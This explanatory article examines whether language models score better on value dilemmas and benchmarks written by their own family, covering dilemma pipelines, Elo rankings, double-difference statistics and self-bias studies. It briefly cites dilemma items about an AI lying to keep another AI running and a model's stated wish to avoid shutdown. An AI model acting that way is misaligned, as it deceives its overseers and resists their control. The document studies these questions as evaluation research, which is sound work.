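# Home-field advantage for language models answering dilemmas written by their own model family

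## How language models write and answer value dilemmas

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for advice about jobs, families and illness, and companies increasingly let them act on their own. Researchers therefore want to know which value a model tends to choose when two conflict, such as honesty and kindness. They usually test this with value dilemmas, which are short stories that end in a choice between two defensible actions. A study gives a model hundreds or thousands of these dilemmas and infers from its answers which values it tends to choose over others.

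In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) call value dilemmas contrastive items, meaning that both options are legitimate and there is no answer key. A model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side. Language models very often write the dilemmas as well as answer them. Three of four well-known scenario banks that Didenko and colleagues reviewed were entirely synthetic. This could create a home-field advantage, in which a model looks more consistent, principled or aligned on dilemmas written by a model from its own family than on dilemmas from elsewhere.

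### Why models write the questions

The practice goes back to work that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first released in 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) wanted to test models for 154 behaviours, including political views, personality traits and a stated wish to avoid shutdown. Paying people to write the questions would have been slow and expensive, and there was no existing data for the newer behaviours.

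For most of the tests, the researchers gave one model a description of a person, such as "is agreeable", and had it list statements that this person would agree with, then statements that the person would reject. A second model estimated how likely each statement's label (agree or reject) was to be correct. Out of 5,000 statements per label, the researchers kept at most 500 whose labels the second model was most confident in, and turned each into a yes/no question about whether the respondent would say it. Crowdworkers rated a sample 4.4 out of 5 for relevance and found 95.5% of the labels correct, though they also noticed limited variety and weaker items on complex topics.

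Anthropic made the model that wrote the statements, the model that filtered them and the models under test. The filtering model was the preference model (a model that scores replies during training) that had helped to train the model that wrote the statements. This was a natural approach for a first study of one company's models, and some later research on values uses similar arrangements.

Cost is still the plainest reason to let models write dilemmas. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) ran a tournament in which 18 models set each other programming puzzles for about $2,400 in total, while the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test written by human experts, offered a $500,000 prize pool for its questions. Unlike a dilemma, though, a puzzle has a solution that a computer can check. Privacy is another reason. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) preferred synthetic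 stories to the real moral troubles of Reddit users, who may not know what researchers do with their posts. Models can also write about situations that have no human record, such as an AI system catching another one faking the results of a medical trial.

### From a seed to an answer

A dilemma starts from a seed, a few words that set its topic. The seed can be a pair of values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, used 12 pairs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, in which power, for example, is opposed to universalism. The seed can also be a short question. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025),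 in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, built their dilemma set, AIRiskDilemmas, from 1,040 two-option questions in a collection that Perez and colleagues released. One asks whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions in order to keep that AI running.

The generator, the language model that writes the test items, then turns the seed into a scenario. Chiu, Wang and colleagues asked theirs for exactly three sentences: the background, a short story that creates the conflict, and a question that poses the choice. They asked for a hard case with no definite answer and told the generator not to include any instruction about how the AI in the story should behave. For variety, they showed the generator the dilemmas it had already written from a seed and asked for a completely different one, until they had ten for each seed.

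The following dilemma has the same format. It is invented and belongs to no published set; its seed is the pair *privacy* and *protection*.

> **The care-home dilemma (invented).** You are the assistant model in a care home, and you write the daily report for a resident's daughter, who manages her mother's care. This morning the resident fell in her room. She says she is unhurt and asks you not to tell her daughter, because she fears her daughter will stop her walks in the garden. Do you hide the fall from the daughter?

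The question yields two options. Action 1 is to hide the fall, and Action 2 is to tell the daughter.

Studies differ widely in how much they let the generator decide. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues designed 36 scenario templates and had the generator fill in details and write the narration. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools. A pipeline drafted the tasks, then psychologists vetted every one, repairing the faulty ones and rewriting some from scratch. In AIRiskDilemmas, the generator wrote the whole story on its own.

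Next, a model called the tagger gives each option value tags, labels that record which values the option serves. In the procedure of Chiu, Wang and colleagues, the tagger first names the values behind each action in free phrases and then sorts each phrase into one of 16 classes, such as Privacy, Truthfulness or Care. For the care-home dilemma, hiding the fall might draw the phrases "resident confidentiality" and "self-determination", which would become Privacy and Freedom. Telling the daughter might be tagged Truthfulness and Protection. Another tagger could reasonably put Care on either side, or on both, and nothing in the story settles which is right. The choice matters a lot because the rest of the analysis counts tags and no longer uses the story.

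Chiu, Wang and colleagues had people check the tags on 150 dilemmas by rating how strongly each listed value supported its action. The average rating was 4.25 on a five-point scale. This is decent evidence that the listed values fit, but weaker evidence that the tagger listed the values a person would have thought of first, because the annotators rated only what was already on the list.

The respondent, the model whose values the study measures, then answers the dilemma. In a forced choice it must return only "Action 1" or "Action 2", so the answer needs no interpretation. Other studies let the respondent write freely and pass the text to a judge, another language model that scores or classifies the answers. In the study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, the judge first writes a scale for each question, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then places every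 answer on that scale. A free answer to the care-home dilemma might well offer to sit with the resident while she tells her daughter herself. Neither action allows for that, and the judge has to rate how strongly the answer favours Privacy and how strongly it favours Truthfulness.

### From choices to a value ranking

A single choice shows very little, so researchers combine many choices into a value ranking, which orders values from the one that wins most often to the one that wins least often. The crudest method is to count how often a model selected each value and subtract how often it passed that value over. Chiu, Jiang and Choi do this, and adjust for their generator, GPT-4, having used some values far more than others.

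Counting ignores the strength of the opposition. A win over a value that the model nearly always drops earns as much as a win over its favourite. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. Each dilemma becomes a match between the values on its two sides, every value has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the rate at which value A should beat value B. *Elo Uncovered*, a study of Elo ratings as a way to compare language models, sets out the standard formula, which carries over directly to values:

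expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A and B have equal ratings, each should win half of their conflicts. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. With a 200-point lead, A should win about 76% of the time, and with a 400-point lead about 91%, which is odds of ten to one.

Each match updates the ratings by moving K × (1 − the winner's expected win rate) points from the loser to the winner, where K is a step size the analyst picks. Suppose K is 32, Truthfulness and Privacy have equal ratings, and the respondent tells the daughter about the fall. Truthfulness then gains 16 points and Privacy loses 16. If Privacy had been 200 points ahead, the same answer would have moved about 24 points.

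Elo ratings change after each match, so the order of the dilemmas affects the result. Some analysts therefore resample or reshuffle the matches and repeat the calculation many times. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses AIRiskDilemmas, reports such a bootstrapped Elo ranking. Others, including Dong and colleagues, fit all the ratings at once with a Bradley-Terry model, in which values A and B have strengths a and b, and A beats B with probability a/(a + b). Substituting a = 10^(Ra/400) and b = 10^(Rb/400) gives the Elo formula.

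A ranking of values looks more reliable than the choices it is based on. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. First place may lead second by 3 points, which means each wins about half of their conflicts, or by 150, which means first place wins about 70% of them. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the gaps along with the ranks. The value tags add more uncertainty, because an action often carries several and choosing it credits them all. Telling the daughter raises the ratings of both Truthfulness and Protection, even if only one of them, or neither, influenced the respondent. The same value class can even support both actions in a dilemma. In an example from Chiu, Wang and colleagues, Protection supports both playing down another AI's risks and reporting them accurately.

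The arithmetic also produces ratings when the choices have no consistent order. If a model always puts Privacy above Truthfulness, Truthfulness above Care, and Care above Privacy, all three get the same rating, as rock, paper and scissors do in an example from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). A reader would take the model to be indifferent among them, although it has a firm preference in every pair.

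Besides hiding cycles, pooling can produce an order of values that matches none of the sets of choices that were pooled. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models 12 sets of moral comparisons each. Only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted a single order of moral principles, even by a lenient standard. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models showed a tidy order, and nearly the same one. According to Wasson and colleagues, the averaged orders matched none of the separate sets. They read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word or word fragment, before any reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for models that reason first. The averaging problem does not depend on how the choices were read, and it could also affect value rankings that average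 over thousands of dilemmas.

### Who does which job, and who is related to whom

One model can write a study's dilemmas, tag them, answer them and judge the answers, and models from one family often fill several of these roles. A family here means models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and tagged AIRiskDilemmas, and Claude models were among the respondents. In the 2026 study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the answers, and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the ten respondents. The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three human annotators and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found correlations between about 0.74 and 0.80. These results are reassuring about GPT-4o as a judge, but the comparison didn't test how its wording of the questions affects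 the answers.

The reasons for this overlap are mostly practical. A strong model does every job well, and a team that already has working prompts and a paid account for one has little reason to set up another. A survey of AI values that left out Claude, GPT or Gemini would also interest few people, so if the generator comes from one of these families, models from the same family will almost certainly be among those tested. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues split the query generation equally between two Claude models and OpenAI's o3, because they had noticed that each model had its own style and tended towards certain topics. But Claude 4 Opus alone wrote the scales and scored the answers of all twelve respondents, five of which were Claude models.

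*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways two models can be related. The paper studies judges that favour models trained on text from models related to the judge, but the distinctions also apply to a model that writes dilemmas and a model that answers them.

- **Same model.** GPT-4o answers dilemmas that GPT-4o wrote.
- **Inheritance.** One model descends from the other, either because a developer trained the older model further or because the newer one learned from the older one's outputs. The tie counts in both directions, so the generator may be the parent or the child.
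- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes in one line, with a common design and largely overlapping training data. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are related at least in this way.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, the judges' bias varied with how closely the models were related, so it helps to know which kind of relationship a study involves. People outside the companies often cannot find out. A model's name usually shows which family it belongs to, but a model can also learn from the answers of another company's model, and most developers do not disclose their training data. If another company trained a model on Claude's answers, a study using Claude-written dilemmas would list that model as an outsider even though it is related to Claude.

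## What counts as a home-field advantage

Knowing that a respondent and a generator are related does not show that the relation changed the score. A Claude model may look very consistent on Claude-written dilemmas because it is consistent on all dilemmas, or because those dilemmas make every model look consistent. Home-field advantage is what remains after allowing for both. One can write a respondent's score on one generator's items as a sum of four parts:

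score = overall mean + respondent effect + generator effect + pairing term

The respondent effect is how much higher or lower this respondent scores than the others across all the item sets. The generator effect is how much higher or lower respondents in general score on this generator's items than they usually do. The pairing term, which statisticians call an interaction, is whatever the other parts don't explain about this respondent's score on these items. Home-field advantage is the pairing term for same-family pairs compared with that for pairs from different families.

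### A worked example

Suppose model families A and B each write a set of dilemmas, and one model from each family answers both sets. Each model's score is its consistency, measured here as the share of dilemmas on which it picks the same action after the researcher swaps the order of the options. The numbers are invented because no known study has measured the effect on value dilemmas.

| Respondent | A's items | B's items |
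|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Family B | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The double difference takes A's score on A's items minus its score on B's items, and subtracts the same difference for B:

(0.84 − 0.78) − (0.76 − 0.80) = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

If A's model is steadier in general, both of A's scores rise, and the increase cancels within the first bracket. If A's items are easier in general, the first number in each bracket rises, and the increase cancels when one bracket is subtracted from the other. The remaining 0.10 is the sum of A's and B's home-field advantages, or 0.05 per family if split evenly.

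If the advantage is split evenly, removing it takes 0.05 off each home score. A's model would then score 0.79 on A's items and 0.78 on B's, and B's model would score 0.76 and 0.75. A's model is therefore more consistent by 0.03 on either set, and A's items are easier by 0.01 for either model. With the advantage included, A's model leads by 0.08 on A's items, but B's model leads by 0.02 on B's, so a researcher who used only B's items would conclude that B's model is more consistent.

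### Why the obvious comparisons fail

Showing a home-field advantage requires B's score on B's items, which a study with a single generator doesn't collect. In the table, A beats B by 0.08 on A's items and does 0.06 better on its own items than on B's. Both margins would be the same if the bottom-right score, B's score on its own items, were 0.70 instead of 0.80. But B would then also do 0.06 better on A's items than on its own, so the double difference would be zero. The margins would exist only because A's model is steadier and A's items are easier.

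Ecologists have the same problem with transplant experiments, in which they move plants or animals between sites to see whether populations do best where they evolved. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, discussed two criteria for judging this. "Home vs. away" compares one population across sites, and "local vs. foreign" compares several populations at one site. They preferred "local vs. foreign" because natural selection acts on differences between competitors in the same place.

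Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, showed that both measures are confounded when taken for a single population. "Home vs. away" also reflects the quality of the site, which corresponds to how easy a generator's items are. "Local vs. foreign" also reflects the general vigour of the population, which corresponds to the respondent effect. They recommend comparing the average of all home pairings with the average of all away pairings, which cancels both effects. In the worked example, that gives 0.82 − 0.77 = 0.05, half the double difference. The method extends to any number of families as long as every family answers every set.

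The choice of test can greatly affect whether local adaptation is detected. Blanquart and colleagues simulated 100 locally adapted populations and repeatedly sampled eight of them. The "home vs. away" test detected the adaptation in 9% of the samples, the "local vs. foreign" test in 68%, and their own test in 80%. The "home vs. away" test did poorly because the simulated sites differed a lot in quality. Dilemma sets from different generators could easily differ as much.

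A home-field advantage doesn't require every family's model to score highest on its own family's items. Suppose B's model scored only 0.60 on A's items and 0.70 on its own, while A's model still scored 0.84 on A's items and 0.78 on B's. The double difference would be 0.16, larger than before, even though A's model leads on both sets.

A one-sided comparison can badly misstate a language model's bias, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters*. They had models from four families judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and first measured each judge's bias as its support for its own family's answers minus its support for other families' answers. By this method, the measured bias was 16 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen and −0.4 for the Yi family. But these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When the researchers instead compared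 different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points.

One correction was enough there because every judge gave out the same total support, so no judge could be more generous overall than another. In a value study, respondents to dilemmas can differ in overall consistency and item sets can differ in ease, so the study needs to correct for both.

### What two families cannot settle

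The overall mean, the gap between the respondents, and the gap between the item sets account for three of the four degrees of freedom in the worked example's scores. Only one number, the double difference, is left to describe any interaction between the families. Splitting it evenly, with 0.05 for each family, was an assumption, and other assumptions fit the same four scores perfectly.

| Assumption | A's scores without the effect | B's scores without the effect | Steadier model |
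|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 0.05 at home | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.75 | A, by 0.03 |
| Only A gains, 0.10 at home | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.80 | B, by 0.02 |
| Only B gains, 0.10 at home | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.70 | A, by 0.08 |
| B loses 0.10 away | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.86, 0.80 | B, by 0.02 |

(Each pair gives the score on A's items, then on B's.) So even a perfectly measured double difference does not determine which model is more consistent. It shows that authorship affects the comparison, but not whose score to correct.

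The sample size for a claim that models in general do better at home is the number of families, because each family is one trial of the claim. Using ten thousand dilemmas instead of a hundred would make each of the four scores more precise, but there would still be only four. Kawecki and Ebert point out that any two populations differ through accidents of history, and that an accidental difference can look like a fit to the home site. Similarly, A's generator might happen to write long dilemmas and A's model might happen to handle long texts well, while other families show no such match.

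For this reason Blanquart and colleagues advise against testing for local adaptation with only two populations. Fitting the general effects and one common home term uses all four degrees of freedom in a two-by-two table, leaving none for judging whether the home term is larger than ordinary variation between pairings. Three families give nine scores and leave three degrees of freedom, while four families give sixteen scores and leave eight.

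A third family can also separate A's advantage from B's if the unrelated pairs have no pairing terms. This assumption fails if the third company trained its model on A's outputs. Its score on A's items is then partly a home score, and A's advantage will look too small.

### Scores near the ceiling

A consistency score cannot go above 1, and this alone can produce a double difference. Suppose that A's model contradicts itself exactly half as often as B's, whoever wrote the dilemmas. On A's items, A slips on 10% and B on 20%. B's items are much easier, and there A slips on 2% and B on 4%. The scores are then 0.90 and 0.98 for A, and 0.80 and 0.96 for B:

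(0.90 − 0.98) − (0.80 − 0.96) = −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08

That is nearly as large as the double difference in the worked example, even though A's model isn't specially suited to A's items. On B's items, B scores so close to the maximum that A can lead by at most 0.04. The pairing term is zero when measured by the ratio of slips, and nearly zero when measured by odds, a common choice for scores of this kind. A's odds of a consistent answer are 2.25 times B's on A's items and about 2.04 times B's on B's items.

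Nothing in the data makes one of these scales the correct one, so an advantage that appears on only one of them is weak evidence. A change of leader is much stronger. If A is ahead on A's items and B is ahead on B's, any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher will keep both leads, and the double difference will stay positive. The worked example passes this test and the ceiling example does not, since A leads on both sets there. (The leads still have to be larger than chance would produce.)

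A scoring ceiling can also hide a real advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares rankings, but it also reports raw scores for translation from Chinese into English. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each served as the benchmark and scored all three models' translations on a scale from 1 to 6. Each model scored its own translations highest. When Gemini or GPT-4.1 was the benchmark, all the scores were at least 5.98, and the benchmark model led the other two by between 0.001 and 0.007. When Claude was the benchmark, the scores were between 5.5 and 5.7, and it led the other two by 0.05 and 0.09. The scores don't show whether Claude favoured itself more or only left more room for a difference to appear.

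### Look-alikes and borderline cases

A respondent that is equally consistent on every set of dilemmas has no home-field advantage, however high its scores. If A's model scores 0.92 on both sets and B's scores 0.80 on both, A's lead is entirely a respondent effect. This matters because researchers often choose the strongest models as generators, and a strong model will tend to outscore other models on its own dilemmas even without a home-field advantage.

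Easy items can also be mistaken for a home-field advantage. If the resident in the care-home dilemma had hit her head and could not remember her own name, almost any model would tell the daughter, whichever option came first. A generator that writes many dilemmas like this will make every respondent look steady, including models from its own family. The double difference removes this effect, but comparing A's score on A's items in one paper with B's score on B's items in another can still mislead readers, because that comparison does not separate the ease of the items from other influences on the scores.

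Favouritism by a judge is harder to remove, and whether it cancels out depends on which model judges which answers. Suppose one judge from family A scores all the answers and adds 0.05 to every score of A's model. A's scores rise to 0.89 and 0.83, and the double difference is still 0.10. But if each family's model judges the answers to the dilemmas it wrote, and adds 0.05 to its own family's scores, only the home scores rise. The double difference becomes 0.20, and half of it comes from the judges' favouritism. An addition of 0.05 is realistic, because Awuni and colleagues found same-family biases of between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

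Using a single judge for all the answers only partly guards against bias, because the judge may favour its own family's answers more on some items than on others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of each other's answers with human ratings, so that a model would not look biased merely because its answers were better. Most models favoured their own answers more on open-ended questions than on summaries. If A's generator writes dilemmas that invite longer and freer answers, a judge from A's family may favour A's model more on those dilemmas, and the double difference will include that extra bias. A forced choice avoids this problem because it needs no judge.

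A respondent that has trained on the published dilemmas is the hardest case for the definition. Training on one set of items changes the score on that set alone, so it shows up as a pairing term. But it isn't a home-field advantage, because any model trained on those items could show the same effect, whoever wrote them. If A's model has trained on A's dilemmas, the advantage will look too large, and if it has trained on B's, a real advantage may be hidden.

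Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, found a version of this problem in tests with correct answers. They compared models' relative scores on model-written and human-written tests. Some models seemed to do worse on nearly all the model-written tests. A statistical check suggested that these models, two of the seven in mathematics and four in language understanding, had already seen the human-written questions. This inflated their scores on the human-written tests and made their scores on the model-written ones look low by comparison. Dilemmas have no correct answer to memorise, but a model that has read a published dilemma along with other models' answers may repeat those answers and so look steadier than it is.

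A successor model may answer dilemmas that an older model from the same family wrote. These are still home items, but the advantage may be weaker than for the generator itself. Suppose A releases a new model that scores 0.90 on the old A dilemmas and 0.88 on B's, while the scores of B's model don't change. The new model's home score is higher than its predecessor's 0.84, but the double difference has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, so most of the improvement is general.

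It is still unclear whether models have a home-field advantage on dilemmas written by older models in their family. The nearest evidence comes from judging, where Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated answers from the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet higher than their quality explained. GPT judges also favoured models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Some families therefore seem to keep a recognisable style across versions, but recognising an answer from the same family is a different task from answering a dilemma from it. A newer model may also have seen its predecessor's dilemmas in training, since it was usually trained after they became public. Testing it on new, unpublished dilemmas from the same predecessor would show how much of its home score depends on that exposure.

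## Self-written tests with right answers

Benchmark researchers have measured something close to a home-field advantage on tests whose questions have correct answers. They call it self-bias, meaning that a model scores too well on a test it wrote, graded or both. Yuan and colleagues published the most detailed measurement in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

### Seven models take one another's tests

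Yuan and colleagues had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with 50 questions per topic and an answer key. Every model then took every test. For comparison, the models also took two established human-written tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

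relative performance = model's accuracy / reference models' average accuracy

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 60% on the human-written test, where the average is also 60%, and 55% on its own test, where the average is 50%. Its relative performance is 1.00 on the first and 1.10 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10, even though its raw score is lower on its own test.

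The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, but the models differed a lot.

| Model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021* | 0.006* |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013* |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008* | −0.006* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027* |

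The asterisks mark models that had probably seen the human-written questions in training, according to the earlier statistical check. These models have the lowest values in both columns, as one would expect from contamination. Contamination also raises the reference average on the human-written test, which makes the other models look weaker there and inflates their self-bias. However, the check compares each model's score on the human-written test with the score predicted from its results on model-written tests, so it cannot distinguish a model that memorized the human-written questions from one that is unusually weak on model-written ones.

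The individual values in the table are therefore unreliable, but the averages are much more reliable. The seven models served as the reference group, so their relative performances average exactly 1 on any test, including the human-written one. Contamination can move individual models above or below 1 on that test, but not their average. The average self-bias is therefore how far above 1 the models' average relative performance is on their own tests.

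This also lets us compare all home scores with all away scores, as the ecologists in the previous section recommend. In mathematics, the seven home scores average 1.103. All 49 scores average 1, so the 42 away scores average about 0.983, and the gap is 0.12. In language understanding, the gap is about 0.067. General ability and test difficulty cancel out of both gaps.

The size of the effect is less certain. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for more than half of the mathematics total, and the other six values average only 0.056. A ratio also exaggerates differences on hard tests. A self-bias of 0.39 corresponds to about 12 percentage points if the average accuracy is 30%, and 27 points if it is 70%.

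Yuan and colleagues repeated the measurement with a third subject (commonsense reasoning), a second method of writing tests, and a pool of 16 possible reference models. Average self-bias was between 0.08 and 0.14 in all six combinations of subject and method. The result therefore doesn't depend on one method of writing tests, although the same seven generators wrote all of them.

### Phrasing, choice of questions and answer keys

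A model could do well on its own test because the wording is easy for it to interpret, the questions cover facts it has learned, or the answer key contains the same mistakes it makes when answering. To separate these explanations, Yuan and colleagues had the model supply one component of a test and took the others from elsewhere.

- **Phrasing.** The model reworded the human-written questions, and the human answer key stayed the same.
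- **Choice of questions.** The model wrote the questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded them and wrote the key. This was meant to be a job for human annotators, but they would have been impractical for so many tests.
- **Wrong answer keys.** The model wrote a new key for the human-written questions, whose wording stayed the same.

In each case, the researchers subtracted the model's relative performance on the original human-written test.

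| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Choice of questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong answer keys | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias on the full test | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong keys make up 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. If a model calculates 12 for a problem whose answer is 14, it may write 12 in the key and later answer 12 again. It then gets a point for its mistake, while a model that answers 14 is marked wrong. This could have happened often, because o3-mini judged only about 88% of the keys in the mathematics tests to be correct. The share ranged from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B.

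The number of errors in the answer key doesn't predict the self-bias well, though, because an error only helps a model that repeats it. Qwen-Plus (82%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (83%) had the two least accurate keys, but their self-biases in mathematics were 0.058 and 0.39.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models score at least as well with their own answer keys as with keys written by a randomly chosen model from the group. Suppose one model answers a two-option question with A 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. If each writes a key and then answers again, the first agrees with its own key 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and the second 52% of the time. Each agrees with the other's key only 44% of the time. The proof depends only on models agreeing with themselves more than with each other, not on which answer is correct, so it may also matter for dilemmas. The result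 holds on average but not for every model, since a model that alternates between two answers may score higher with a key from a model that always gives the one it chooses more often.

The three parts add up to more than the whole, by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. They were measured separately under different conditions, so they need not sum to the whole. One likely reason for the excess is that the models wrote the answer keys for this experiment on human-written questions, where they may make more mistakes than on their own questions. The percentages are therefore shares of a sum that doesn't occur in any actual test.

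This matters most for the two smaller parts, phrasing and choice of questions. Measured directly, they together add 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. But if wrong answer keys contribute their full measured amount to the complete test, only 0.011 and 0.003 remain for everything else. The direct measurements are better evidence that both effects exist, but the effects could easily be smaller in a complete test.

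The ranking of the three causes is also not entirely certain. When Yuan and colleagues tested fixes on mathematics questions, self-bias fell from 0.1205 to 0.1074 when models reworded each other's questions, but only to 0.1109 when they corrected the answer keys. The corrections were a weak treatment, though, because they raised the keys' accuracy by less than two percentage points. In language understanding, correcting the keys helped far more than rewording.

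Using o3-mini instead of people affects the estimate for choice of questions and the accuracy figures for the keys, but not the estimates for phrasing and wrong keys, which rely on human-written questions. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same company as o3-mini. If they make the same mistakes as o3-mini or perform better on its wording, their scores on the questions it reworded and answered will be too high. Contamination could make the wrong-key estimate too low, because a model that has memorized the official answers will write an unusually accurate key for those questions.

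Developers have since replaced all seven models with much stronger ones. On questions of the same difficulty, stronger models make fewer mistakes, so the largest part of the effect should shrink. It may not shrink if researchers ask stronger generators for harder questions, as they usually do when older tests become too easy. The figures show that self-bias can be substantial and what can cause it, but they are not estimates for current models.

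### Why rankings can survive

In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) found that a model-written test ranked eight models in the same order as a human-written one. They built a system that turns documents into test questions and used it to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used human-written knowledge test, from a few Wikipedia pages each. The new questions were harder on average, but the rank correlation between the models' average scores on the two versions was 1.00.

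Agreement was much weaker within subjects, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 between the new and original scores across the 56 model-subject pairs. The perfect match between the overall rankings also depends on very small gaps. When the seven subject scores are averaged, the models in second, third and fourth place on the new test have 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, so an advantage of one percentage point for one of them could have changed the order. The same models scored between 78% and 83% on the original questions. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly from these and would give a correlation of about 0.93.

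The study did not test for a home-field advantage. All eight respondents were Qwen or Llama models, and Shashidhar and colleagues do not name the model that generated the recreated subjects. If it belonged to neither family, no respondent answered questions written by its own family. If it was a Qwen or Llama model, finding an advantage would require a second set of questions from the other family.

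A ranking can be correct despite self-bias, because an advantage changes the order only when it is larger than the gap to the next model. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in tests of search systems. Such a test needs search queries and an answer key, which consists of judgments about which passages are relevant. The study compared human judgments with GPT-4's on 82 queries, 51 written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model called T5.

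Using GPT-4's judgments as the answer key raised scores in general. It raised those of GPT-based search systems by a further 0.032 on a common measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1. On a second measure the extra gain was 0.018, which could have been due to chance. The systems' rankings still agreed moderately to strongly with those from human queries and judgments. The evidence that GPT-based systems also benefit when GPT-4 writes the queries is weaker. Rahmani and colleagues plotted higher scores for these systems on such queries, but their statistical model did not include that combination.

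### Looking for the effect elsewhere

An earlier study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), introduced a "bias factor" for models tested on data they had generated. Smaller models did slightly better on their own data, while larger models showed no significant bias. This would make sense if mistakes in the data cause much of this bias, since larger models usually make fewer mistakes.

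Results since then have been mixed, partly because of how the tests were built. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), models compete by setting each other questions whose answers a computer can check. At first, several models wrote questions they could not answer. After the researchers removed such questions, four of the five remaining models did best on their own questions and the fifth came close. But removing the questions a model gets wrong raises its score on the rest, even if it has no special understanding of its own questions. The same problem arises whenever a model checks its own questions and keeps only those it can answer reliably.

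In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models from at least six families write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other minds. They filtered out faulty questions and used automatic checks for most of the scoring. They then subtracted each respondent's average score on other families' tests from its average score on its own family's tests. On one set of tests, most gaps were small and positive, but Claude's and Qwen3's were negative. A negative gap in this "home vs. away" comparison may only mean that the family wrote harder tests.

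The same uncertainty affects *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), in which models carry out tasks with live software tools. On average, models did 0.5 percentage points better on tasks from their own family, but the gaps for individual models were very large. GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1 did better on their own families' tasks, by 28.2 and 25.5 points, while MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, by 19.0 and 18.5 points. Differences in task difficulty could explain much of this. The gaps still affect the published results, because GLM-5.1's overall score falls from 50.3% to 46.4% without its own family's tasks, which takes it from a clear second place to level with third.

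*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motivations, comes closer to measuring the double difference. Models from the generator's family scored 5.88 points higher overall than other models, but their lead was not reliably larger on the model-written tasks than on the test's other type of task. Most of the lead therefore seems to reflect general ability.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) provides the best check on the role of answer keys. It tests whether models understand the rules for software versions, such as whether version 1.0.5 satisfies the requirement ">1". In some systems it does not, because ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 60 items each, and another 60 came from official test suites. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and had two independent programs compute each key, keeping an item only if the programs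 agreed. They also put every item to the respondents as the same kind of question, so a generator's phrasing could hardly matter and only its choice of items could still favour its own family.

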